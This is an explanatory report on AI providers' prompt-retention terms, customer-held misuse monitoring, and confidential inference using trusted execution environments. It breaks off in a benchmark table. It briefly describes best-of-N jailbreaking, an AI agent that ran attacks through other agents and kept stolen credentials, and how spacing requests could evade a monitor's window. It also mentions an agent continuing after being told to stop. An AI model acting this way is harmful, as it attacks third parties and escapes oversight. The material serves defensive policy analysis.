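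Providers can usually change both kinds of terms without the customer's signature. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, Anthropic may change its consumer terms at any time, gives at least 30 days' notice of material changes, and treats continued use as agreement. Its 2024 business terms also allowed changes on 30 days' notice, but those changes would "not apply retroactively", so a prompt should stay covered by the terms in force when it was sent.

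The 2024 terms also let Anthropic transfer its contracts to a buyer of substantially all its business. The buyer would take over Anthropic's promises to customers, along with the power to change them on 30 days' notice.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyber security and biology. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would require prompts and answers for both to be kept for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though data from Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform would stay in those clouds. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could use the new models only if they turned retention on.

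Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic later added that thieves sometimes use credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. It also expected the data to help it find harmless requests that its safeguards had blocked, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

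This is a good argument for storing the text somewhere, but not necessarily with the provider. A system that keeps no record of past requests cannot detect that a new one is the three-hundredth version of the same request.

Anthropic does not seem to have wanted the data for profit. It promised not to train on the data, and in a risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that the decision would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. So a provider can withdraw a privacy promise for public safety as well as for profit, and the customer loses the same protection either way.

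Under the June announcement, Anthropic employees could open a retained conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could do this, using tools that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete all the retained data after 30 days, except data that was part of a safety investigation or that the law required it to keep.

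Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version of the same document, gives weaker assurances. It allows longer retention of anything that automated systems have flagged, replaces "potential serious harm" with "potential harm", and no longer mentions the tools that prevent copying. Anthropic may not have changed its practice, but customers that relied on the June wording now have weaker assurances to cite, and nobody asked them to agree to the change.

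### Why the rule probably broke no contract

Anthropic calls the models under this rule "covered models". Under its *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their use of these models, and this "supersedes any modified retention commitments", including zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that a company that had negotiated zero data retention would lose it for any traffic it sent to the new models, with no way to opt out.

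Even so, a customer would have struggled to sue, because on 9 June Anthropic did not start keeping anything it had already promised to delete. The retention rule depended on the model, so customers who stayed with older Claude models kept ZDR. Those who wanted both a newer model and ZDR could turn retention on in one workspace and leave it off in the others.

The customers' position still got worse, because even a permanent right to ZDR is worth less if it applies only to models that are falling behind, which a customer may no longer want to use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company decides which models are covered, based on whether they are a substantial step up from earlier generations and could do more harm if misused. By 9 November, the list contained six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

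Customers can also lose protection through a supplier. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch to a model of this class overnight. For example, a hospital might buy dictation software from a company with a ZDR contract, and that company might then move to Fable 5 and turn retention on. Patients would have their words stored for 30 days, although neither they nor the hospital had chosen the new model. Forrester advised customers to write retention rules for outside models into their vendor contracts.

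### How customers reacted

Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to a report by The Verge that Reuters relayed on 10 June. The concern was over customer data and confidential information. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, reported that flagged content could be retained for up to two years.

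The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does not forbid a supplier to store data for 30 days if there is a lawful purpose and a proper contract. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) therefore overstates the legal obstacle in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. TNW's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more accurate in calling such retention "awkward to sign off".

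The practical obstacles were serious. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that a company that adds a supplier to store sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were not among the people permitted.

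On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It accepted Anthropic's premise that some dangers appear only across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. To address this, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for such patterns while the customer holds the text of the conversations.

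Anthropic changed course on 1 September and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also moves the stored text to the customer's own cloud account. It said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR until the system was ready. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank classed as globally systemically important.

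It is not certain that customers forced this. Techzine relayed a Bloomberg source's claim that Anthropic had begun introducing the new system before the criticism started. That is plausible, since designing such a system with more than 100 companies takes time. The interim offer looks more like a concession. It needed no new technology, so Anthropic could have made it in June, and it meant giving up data that the company had called essential for detecting attacks. Anthropic may have judged that customers it had vetted were less likely to attack anyone, but attackers could still use credentials stolen from a vetted customer, such as a bank.

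### The position in November

Anthropic still has a retention requirement, although Willing's headline reported that the company was dropping it. As of November, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from covered models for at least 30 days by default. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the three Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may also offer the Fable models with ZDR to their business customers. The interim offer does not include the Mythos models.

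*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. For customers still on the interim arrangement, Anthropic states that it "may modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse". Misuse is only one example of a reason, so Anthropic can end the arrangement without accusing a customer of anything.

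In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves a similar right to make models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after telling them in writing. It can do this in two ways. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, but no person reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI does not commit to any particular grounds for imposing Private Retention. Under Safety Retention, it may store content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, but only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

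OpenAI's August announcement called ZDR a "clear promise", and for most eligible customers it may well remain one. The two companies' powers differ mainly in whom they affect. Anthropic applied its rule to every customer of a model, so they complained together. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from one customer at a time, and that customer may not know whether anyone else has received the same letter.

### What a customer could prove

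A customer who suspects that a provider has secretly kept their prompts has almost no way to check, because keeping them changes neither the answers nor the bill. If the provider has trained on the prompts, the model may occasionally reproduce them, but storing them without training doesn't have this effect. Evidence is more likely to come from a whistleblower, a data breach or documents released in another party's lawsuit.

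The contracts give customers little help in checking whether the provider keeps its promises. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI will supply an independent auditor's report on its security controls once a year on request, but such a report does not trace what happened to one customer's prompts. Anthropic offers some organisations logs of when its staff have opened the organisation's data. Customers can use these to catch a careless or dishonest employee, but a provider that lies about retention could also leave entries out of the log.

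Both companies' agreements sent disputes to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. An arbitrator can order a provider to hand over records, but the customer first needs enough evidence to justify bringing a case. Because arbitration is private, other customers may never learn of a breach that affected them too.

The contract limits how much a customer who wins a claim can recover. OpenAI's agreement capped damages at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and a few other cases. Anthropic's 2024 terms set a similar cap and excluded damages for lost profits. For beta services, Anthropic's current limit is $1,000 or the last year's fees, whichever is less.

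Suppose a chemical company pays $200,000 a year for a model, and the provider carelessly lets a rival see a formula worth $20 million. If the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, the company would recover at most 1 per cent of its loss. It could recover more by showing that the provider acted deliberately, but that is even harder to prove from outside than carelessness.

Both agreements also allow for an order to stop using or disclosing the data. Such an order is valuable if it comes early. It can make a provider delete a file, but it cannot make researchers forget what they learned from it, and removing one customer's text from a trained model may require retraining the model.

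### Regulators

A regulator can demand records that customers never see. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. FTC staff warned in *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024) that a company may break the law if it quietly and retroactively changes its terms to give itself wider rights over data.

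The FTC had already taken this position in 2004, when it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of renting out customers' details after promising not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. It settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

Anthropic announced its 30-day rule and applied it only to future use of new models. A customer would have a much stronger complaint if a provider trained on prompts it had already collected under a promise not to train on them.

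In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena does not mean either company has broken a promise, but it could uncover internal records that no customer could get.

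The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds in court. But it can require a company to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had to do so in 2021 after the FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. Everalbum's models were small, and a regulator would be much more reluctant to order the deletion of a model that a billion people use, especially if the improper data made up a tiny part of its training data.

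In Europe, the GDPR gives customers more rights. A supplier that handles personal data for a business must follow the business's documented instructions, provide the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it takes on the full legal duties of a company that decides how to use personal data, including showing that its use is lawful. Anthropic's terms treat the data it retains from cloud platforms as data it processes on the customer's behalf. A regulator might question this, since Anthropic's monitoring also protects Anthropic and the public.

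European authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. They can also act quickly. In March 2023, Italy's authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks while OpenAI added privacy notices and a way to object to training. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, advised that they could order a company to erase a model built on unlawfully processed data. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so it would not protect the chemical company's formula.

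### The case for contracts

Despite these weaknesses, a contract is the cheapest protection a business can get, and it applies to the strongest hosted models. The customer does not have to install special hardware or settle for a smaller model. Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, though customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage.

ZDR also works well against some of the dangers users are most likely to face. Most companies keep most of their contracts, and once an honest provider deletes a prompt, no later owner, intruder or court can get it from that provider. A written promise gives regulators a standard to hold the company to, and employees who object to a breach something definite to cite.

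Large customers can take their business elsewhere as well as go to court. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it was offering ZDR, and Anthropic gave large customers an interim version within two weeks. A two-person law firm has the same duty of confidentiality as a large one, but losing its business would hardly matter to Anthropic. The small firm can request the new safeguards through the form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, which warns that a request does not guarantee access.

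## Monitoring for misuse when the customer holds the data

Providers want to compare requests over time, but customers don't want providers to hold any of their text. This conflict is behind the 30-day rule, and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are both attempts to resolve it. In both systems, the customer can store the conversations while the provider's software scans them. Anthropic's system reached public beta in November.

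Both systems are meant to keep the provider's employees away from the text, but the provider's software still reads it.

### Why someone has to store the text

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anthropic's September threat report, which described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

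Linking requests helps expose such attacks and also reduces false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people at a bank use a model. In a given month, 1 per cent of them ask about a weakness in some piece of software, and 1 per cent ask which security tools would notice an intruder. A filter that flags either question will flag about 200 people. If asking one question is unrelated to asking the other, a filter that flags only people who ask both will flag about one. In a real bank, the security team routinely asks both, so someone who knows the staff still has to review the flags.

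The provider could store less than the full text of conversations, for example only a running risk score for each account. But it could not then search past conversations for a newly discovered kind of attack, and nobody could check whether a high score was a mistake.

### An alert under Anthropic's design

Suppose a thief steals a bank engineer's credentials for Claude. On Monday, the thief asks about a weakness in another company's software. On Thursday, in a new session, the thief asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it.

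Both requests reach the model as plaintext, and the safeguards that check each request separately flag neither. The system then transfers the prompts and answers to cloud storage that the bank controls. The bank decides who may open the files, logs each access and can encrypt the files with its own key. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

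Anthropic's monitoring software scans a rolling window of the bank's traffic. Anthropic says the software looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. On Thursday, it connects the two sessions and creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers. The bank's security team collects the alert from its storage or through an API, then looks up the conversations in its own files. If the engineer was on holiday that week, the team cancels the engineer's credentials.

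The longer the window, the more slowly an attacker must work to stay hidden. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed the window's length. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that customers must store the data for the same 30 days as before, but The Stack reports that they can apply their own retention policies. Both would be right if 30 days is a minimum. In that case, a thief who waited five weeks between the two questions might escape notice.

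Anthropic announced customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a bank that wants all three must turn on each one. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its own environment. The bank then has to trust Amazon or Google with the text, which may be easier if it already keeps other records there.

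### The same alert under OpenAI's design

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper that month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, summarises the accompanying implementation guide.

According to Convective, OpenAI's system stores a conversation only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. If neither happens on Monday, the thief's first question leaves no record. If either does, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the bank's own Amazon or Microsoft storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the file's location, but no copy of the file.

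Storing only some conversations leaves less text for an intruder to steal, but the software cannot link conversations it never stored. If the classifier flags nothing and the system stores a random one in 100 requests, an attacker who sends 300 versions of a forbidden request has a 95 per cent chance of leaving at least one record, but the thief who asks two questions has only a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving a record of both.

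If the software does link the thief's questions, the bank receives the full alert, which it can fetch with a command listed in OpenAI's *API Reference*. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own files. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose to share relevant information. A customer may therefore have to show OpenAI a confidential conversation to win an appeal.

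Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in August in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved to customer-held cases too. It may still know something about them, because it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, even for customers with zero data retention, to enforce its usage policy.

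### What a customer-managed key controls

Cloud companies sell key-management services that store a customer's encryption keys and control their use. Typically, the AI provider encrypts a batch of records with a data key, and the customer's key service encrypts that data key. To read the records, the provider's software must send the service a request to decrypt the data key. The service checks the request against the customer's rules and logs it.

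The customer can withdraw access to the key at any time, which makes the stored records unreadable to the provider and to any company that later buys it. This is much stronger protection than a promise to delete the records. But the monitoring needs access to the key, so the provider's software can normally read whatever the key protects. The log may record that the software requested the key at 3 a.m., but not what it searched for or whether it copied anything. Withdrawing access also stops the monitoring, and the provider could respond by withdrawing the customer's access to the model.

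Control of the encryption key matters most when the provider stores the text. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store conversations on its own infrastructure under keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI's staff have no copy of. OpenAI can also impose an arrangement called Private Retention on a customer in place of zero data retention. Its documentation now describes Private Retention as a form of Private Safety Processing and says the logs are encrypted, but does not specify who holds the key. OpenAI lets customers use their own keys for content that its API features store, but it treats abuse-monitoring logs as a separate kind of data. A customer that OpenAI moves to Private Retention should therefore ask whose key protects the logs.

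### Whether software access counts as access

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes what a company's employees can access from what its systems can access. Software written by the provider has to unlock and read the text to scan it, wherever the customer stores it. Anthropic lists egress fees, which cloud companies charge for data leaving their networks, among the customer's costs. This suggests that in some set-ups the text leaves the customer's account for scanning.

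Such scanning counts as access by the provider, because the provider decides what the software does with the text. Both designs fail the standard for encrypted messaging, under which the platform must not learn even whether a message contains a given word.

These arrangements still protect users against several dangers. The provider has no archive of conversations for a curious employee, an intruder or a new owner to read. But a dishonest provider can copy each prompt while the model is answering it, without touching the customer's storage.

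A customer can check where the stored copies are, who has opened them, when the provider's software requested the key and which alerts have arrived. The customer can't use those records to confirm that no other copy exists or that the software sends out only alerts. Gogia thinks the architecture is workable and that verification is the hard part. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, which was before OpenAI's white paper.

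### What an alert reveals

An alert gives the provider information about the customer. If a drug company that has never triggered a biology alert triggers ten in a week, the provider might guess that the company has begun work on a dangerous pathogen.

A single alert carries little information. With eight categories and four levels of severity, for example, an alert could take 32 values, which is five bits. But the provider decides what the software looks for, so it can use each alert to answer a specific question, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

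The provider writes the detection rules in both designs. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said of the bank's arrangement with Anthropic, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Software that looks for malware could be changed to look for a rival's product plans, or for criticism of a government that had ordered the search. The bank's access logs would look much the same, because the software would open the same files.

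Neither company has announced any such use, and both describe narrow purposes. Anthropic also rules out using the text to train models or classifiers. Sending the full alert to the customer helps prevent an honest provider from gradually widening what it monitors for. A bank that started receiving alerts about trade-union meetings would complain, but it wouldn't know to complain if the provider withheld those alerts.

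Publishing the rules in full would let customers check them directly, but it would also let attackers rewrite their requests until none of the rules applied. An independent examiner could instead read the rules in confidence, but customers would still need to know that the provider was running the version the examiner had read.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and protected hardware that can prove which software it is running give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties with this approach. Updates are especially awkward for misuse monitoring because detection rules have to change whenever attackers change tactics.

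### The work that moves to the customer

Help Net Security observed that the customer's own security team must now handle the alerts. Customers asked for this, but handling the alerts will probably cost them more than storing the data.

Suppose a bank sends a million requests a day, and each request and its answer together average 200 kilobytes. Thirty days of text comes to about 6,000 gigabytes. Storing it costs about $140 a month at Amazon's standard American price of roughly 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month. Fees for moving it out of Amazon's network might add several hundred dollars. If the software flags one request in 100,000 and each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the bank needs five hours of skilled work every day. A large bank already has people who do this, but a two-person law firm doesn't.

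The customer also takes on the risk of holding the archive. Before these systems, a company with zero data retention might have had no complete record of its staff's conversations with the model. Now it has up to 30 days of those conversations, which an intruder or an opponent in a lawsuit could try to get.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises the question of whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs on a customer's servers, which neither company had addressed. American courts can order companies outside a lawsuit to produce documents, so the person suing could seek the logs directly from the customer. A party to an American lawsuit must also produce documents it controls, even if someone else holds them, and the person suing might argue that the provider controls the logs because its software can open them. OpenAI's index could show which customers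 have records. Still, the person suing would have to pursue many companies, each with its own lawyers, to gather what the plaintiffs in the New York Times case got from one company.

### The case for monitoring

Leaving the text unscanned for the sake of privacy is harder to defend now that models can do more harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber security. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

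If nobody can connect requests over time, a thief with a bank's credentials can carry out attacks with such a model for weeks, as long as each request looks ordinary. The victims would include companies that had never dealt with the provider, and the bank would suffer too, because the attacks would appear to come from its account. Monitoring may also catch a fault in the model, such as an agent carrying on after its user has told it to stop.

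Many customers already watch for misuse by their own staff, and they could do all the monitoring themselves. A system that combines the customer's knowledge with the provider's should work better than either alone. The provider learns from attacks on thousands of customers and can update everyone's detection at once, while a customer such as a bank sees only its own traffic. But the bank knows who its engineers are and what they were supposed to be doing.

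Keeping the provider's staff from reading the text makes the system less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. But if the reviewers work for a malicious customer, the warnings go to the attacker. A front company for a criminal group would ignore its Safety Cases. Anthropic reduces this danger by offering the system only to organisations it has approved. OpenAI's design deals with the danger more directly because OpenAI learns each alert's category and severity and can suspend the account, though sharing this information makes the alerts less private.

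Either design is a clear improvement for a bank or hospital that would otherwise have to let the provider store its data for 30 days. Compared with ordinary zero data retention, both designs give the customer a chance of catching stolen credentials, but the customer loses the safety of having no archive.

### Consumers are left out

TNW reports that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic's is only for organisations. Both companies already store consumers' chats on their own servers and can scan them there.

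Customer-held monitoring would be hard to extend to consumers. Most people have no cloud storage account set up for the purpose and no security team. An alert about misuse would usually go to the person who triggered it, so the provider would have to receive at least part of the alert to stop someone who meant harm.

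## Confidential inference and how attestation works

Even when the customer stores the conversations, the provider has each prompt as plaintext while the model answers it. Confidential inference is meant to remove that access. The model runs in a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the user's device checks which software is running there before sending the prompt.

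Confidential inference works with large models on hardware that cloud companies already rent out, often with a small loss of speed. However, many such services hide prompts only from the company that owns the machines, so the company that owns the model can still read them.

### Inside a trusted execution environment

Companies that rent computing power usually get a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares physical hardware with other virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine, including any prompts in it.

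A confidential virtual machine prevents the hypervisor from reading its memory. Intel's version of the technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it creates internally and never gives to any software, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor can also detect tampering and that it destroys the keys when the environment shuts down. Debugging tools would otherwise let an operator pause a program and inspect its data, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) disables them, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

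Inside the TEE, the model works on plaintext, so it gives its usual answers and the arithmetic itself runs at close to normal speed. Most of that arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate chip that needs its own protection. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, and the newer Blackwell chips have one too.

An H100 cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. As Li, Gim and Zhong (2024) explain in *Confidential Prompting*, data has to pass through ordinary memory that the operator can read, so the sender encrypts it and the receiver decrypts it. The H100 protects its own memory by blocking outside access rather than by encrypting it.

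A user who relies on a TEE no longer has to trust the machine's operator, but does have to trust the chipmakers. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a protection to hold. Here it includes the Intel or AMD processor, the NVIDIA GPU and its driver, and everything running inside the virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

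### One request, step by step

Suppose the lawyer wants to send the draft settlement offer to a model in a TEE. The lawyer's app, the client, first needs the measurement of the software that should be running there. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the program, and changing even one character of the program produces a completely different hash. The client then requests an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it has loaded.

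1. The client sends a fresh random number, and the hardware must include it in its signed report. This proves that the hardware made the report after the client asked. Without the number, the operator could replay a report saved last month, before someone replaced the software.

2. The hardware signs a report that contains the random number, the measurement and a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message to that key, but only the TEE holds the private key that decrypts it. If the report left out the public key, the operator could forward a genuine report from an honest TEE, give the client a key of its own and read everything the client sent.

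3. The client checks the signature. The manufacturer has certified the chip's signing key, so the client can trace the signature back to Intel or AMD. This proves that the report comes from a real TEE. A client that skipped the check would accept a report from an ordinary program imitating one.

4. The client compares the measurement with the value it expects and confirms that debugging is off. Otherwise a genuine TEE could be running a program that saves every prompt to a file.

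5. The client checks the GPU. In the system that Li and colleagues built, the virtual machine gets a signed token about the GPU from NVIDIA's attestation service, then includes a hash of that token in the processor's own report. Without this check, the TEE might pass the decrypted draft to an unprotected GPU.

6. The client encrypts the draft to the public key and sends it. The provider's front end now carries data it cannot read. If the encryption ended at the front end, as it does with an ordinary web connection, the operator could read the draft before it reached the TEE.

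7. The model runs, and the TEE encrypts the answer before releasing it. An unencrypted answer would give away the whole offer, because the lawyer asked for a tighter version of the same text.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) writes the basic report as Sign(Hash(code), nonce), where the nonce is the random number. The hardware signs the report with a secret key that never leaves the device. Adding the public key gives Sign(Hash(code), nonce, public key), which ties the software to the connection the client is using.

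The client has to finish its checks before it sends the draft. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing attested gateways, which pass requests on to AI models, let the client verify them only after it has sent the text, when a failed check is too late to protect it. The client is also part of the trusted computing base. If the lawyer uses a web page supplied by the provider, the provider could change the page so that it skips the checks and still shows a padlock.

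A useful measurement covers more than the main program, because the same software may save prompts under one setting and discard them under another. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose measurement also covers the startup commands and the storage attached to the program. In that system, the model server starts only after the GPU has passed its own check.

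### Confidential from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The data owner is the user who supplies the prompt, and the service provider runs the machines. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, Anthropic is the model owner, the business is the data owner and Amazon is the service provider. A company that trains a model and runs it in its own data centre is both model owner and service provider.

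A model owner can use attestation to protect its weights from the host. It encrypts them and keeps the key on a separate key server. When a TEE starts, it sends the key server an attestation report containing a temporary public key. The server checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. The host stores the encrypted weights and supplies the hardware, but never has a readable copy.

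The key server must also be outside the host's control. If the model owner uses the host's own key-management service, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights outside the TEE.

AI companies have strong reasons to use confidential computing, whatever they think about users' privacy. The white paper cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that strongly recommends it for model weights that need protection from the most capable state hackers.

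None of this stops the model owner from reading prompts. The software in the TEE has to decrypt prompts to run the model, and if the model owner wrote that software, it could also send the owner copies. The hardware would protect this software from the host just as it would any other. The white paper treats keeping the model secret and keeping the data secret as independent aims, and a system can achieve either without the other.

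| Arrangement | Can the cloud host read the prompt? | Can the model owner read the prompt? | Who besides the owner can get the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host decrypts the prompt, then passes it into a TEE | Yes | Only if the software in the TEE sends it out | Nobody |
| The user encrypts the prompt to a TEE that runs the model owner's secret software | No | Yes, if the owner designed the software to allow it | Nobody |
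| The user encrypts the prompt to a TEE whose software all sides have checked | No | No | Nobody |
| The user rents a TEE and runs the model in it | No | No | The user |

Li and colleagues describe a TEE under the model owner's control as the standard approach, and many commercial services use it. This setup would protect the lawyer's draft from a rogue administrator at the cloud company, and a warrant served on that company would produce only encrypted data. However, an AI company that wanted to keep the draft could still do so.

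Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the TEE can protect prompts from the model owner only if users can inspect the program's source code. That isn't enough if the model owner alone turns the source code into the finished program, because the owner could add something in the process. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program with the same measurement.

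### Proving which model answered

The measurement may not show which model is running. The white paper recommends a general-purpose loader that fetches the weights after it starts, so the same measured software can run many different models. A provider could then replace an expensive model with a cheaper one without changing the measurement.

To prevent this, the TEE can compute a hash of the weights as it loads them and include it in the attestation. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that an auditor could then verify that a particular set of weights and settings produced a signed answer, without seeing the weights. A hospital that had tested one version of a model could check that its doctors were still getting answers from that version.

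Knowing which model is running can also help protect privacy. A model that can search the web might put part of a confidential prompt into a search query, and another version might do this more often. When several people's data is in the same TEE, the model may reveal one person's data in its answer to another. In Duddu and He's example, Alice holds a patient's medical notes, and Bob may ask whether the symptoms fit a diagnosis but should not learn private details. The hardware cannot detect when an answer reveals too much, so Duddu and He train the model to resist such leaks and check its answers before releasing them.

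Attestation shows that the approved model ran, but not that the model is unbiased or scientifically sound, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. It also gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system, according to *Referential Security*. A company that designed the chips, certified their keys and ran the data centre could sign a false report.

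### What it costs

Confidential mode slows a model down mainly when data or instructions move between chips. The slowdown therefore depends on the hardware, the model and the software that runs it.

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, May 2025) reports tests of one H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. With short prompts of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), confidential mode reduced the number of requests a 3-billion-parameter model could answer per second by 22 per cent. The reduction was only 0.3 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model, because it spends much more of its time on arithmetic. Attestation delayed the start of each chat by two to six seconds. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft, because Azure's virtual machine used closed-source code.

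*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports less encouraging results from one H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper gives these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower, confidential speed instead of the normal speed. The larger model's greater loss seems to contradict the Stanford result. A likely reason is that it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does no more arithmetic than a small model.

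*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the newest multi-GPU figures. Asad and Grunseid ran each test with confidential mode on and off on one server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 3 billion parameters; 256 tokens in, 48 out | 22% |
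| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 32 billion; 256 in, 48 out | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion; 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion; 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion; unmodified software | 34–39% |
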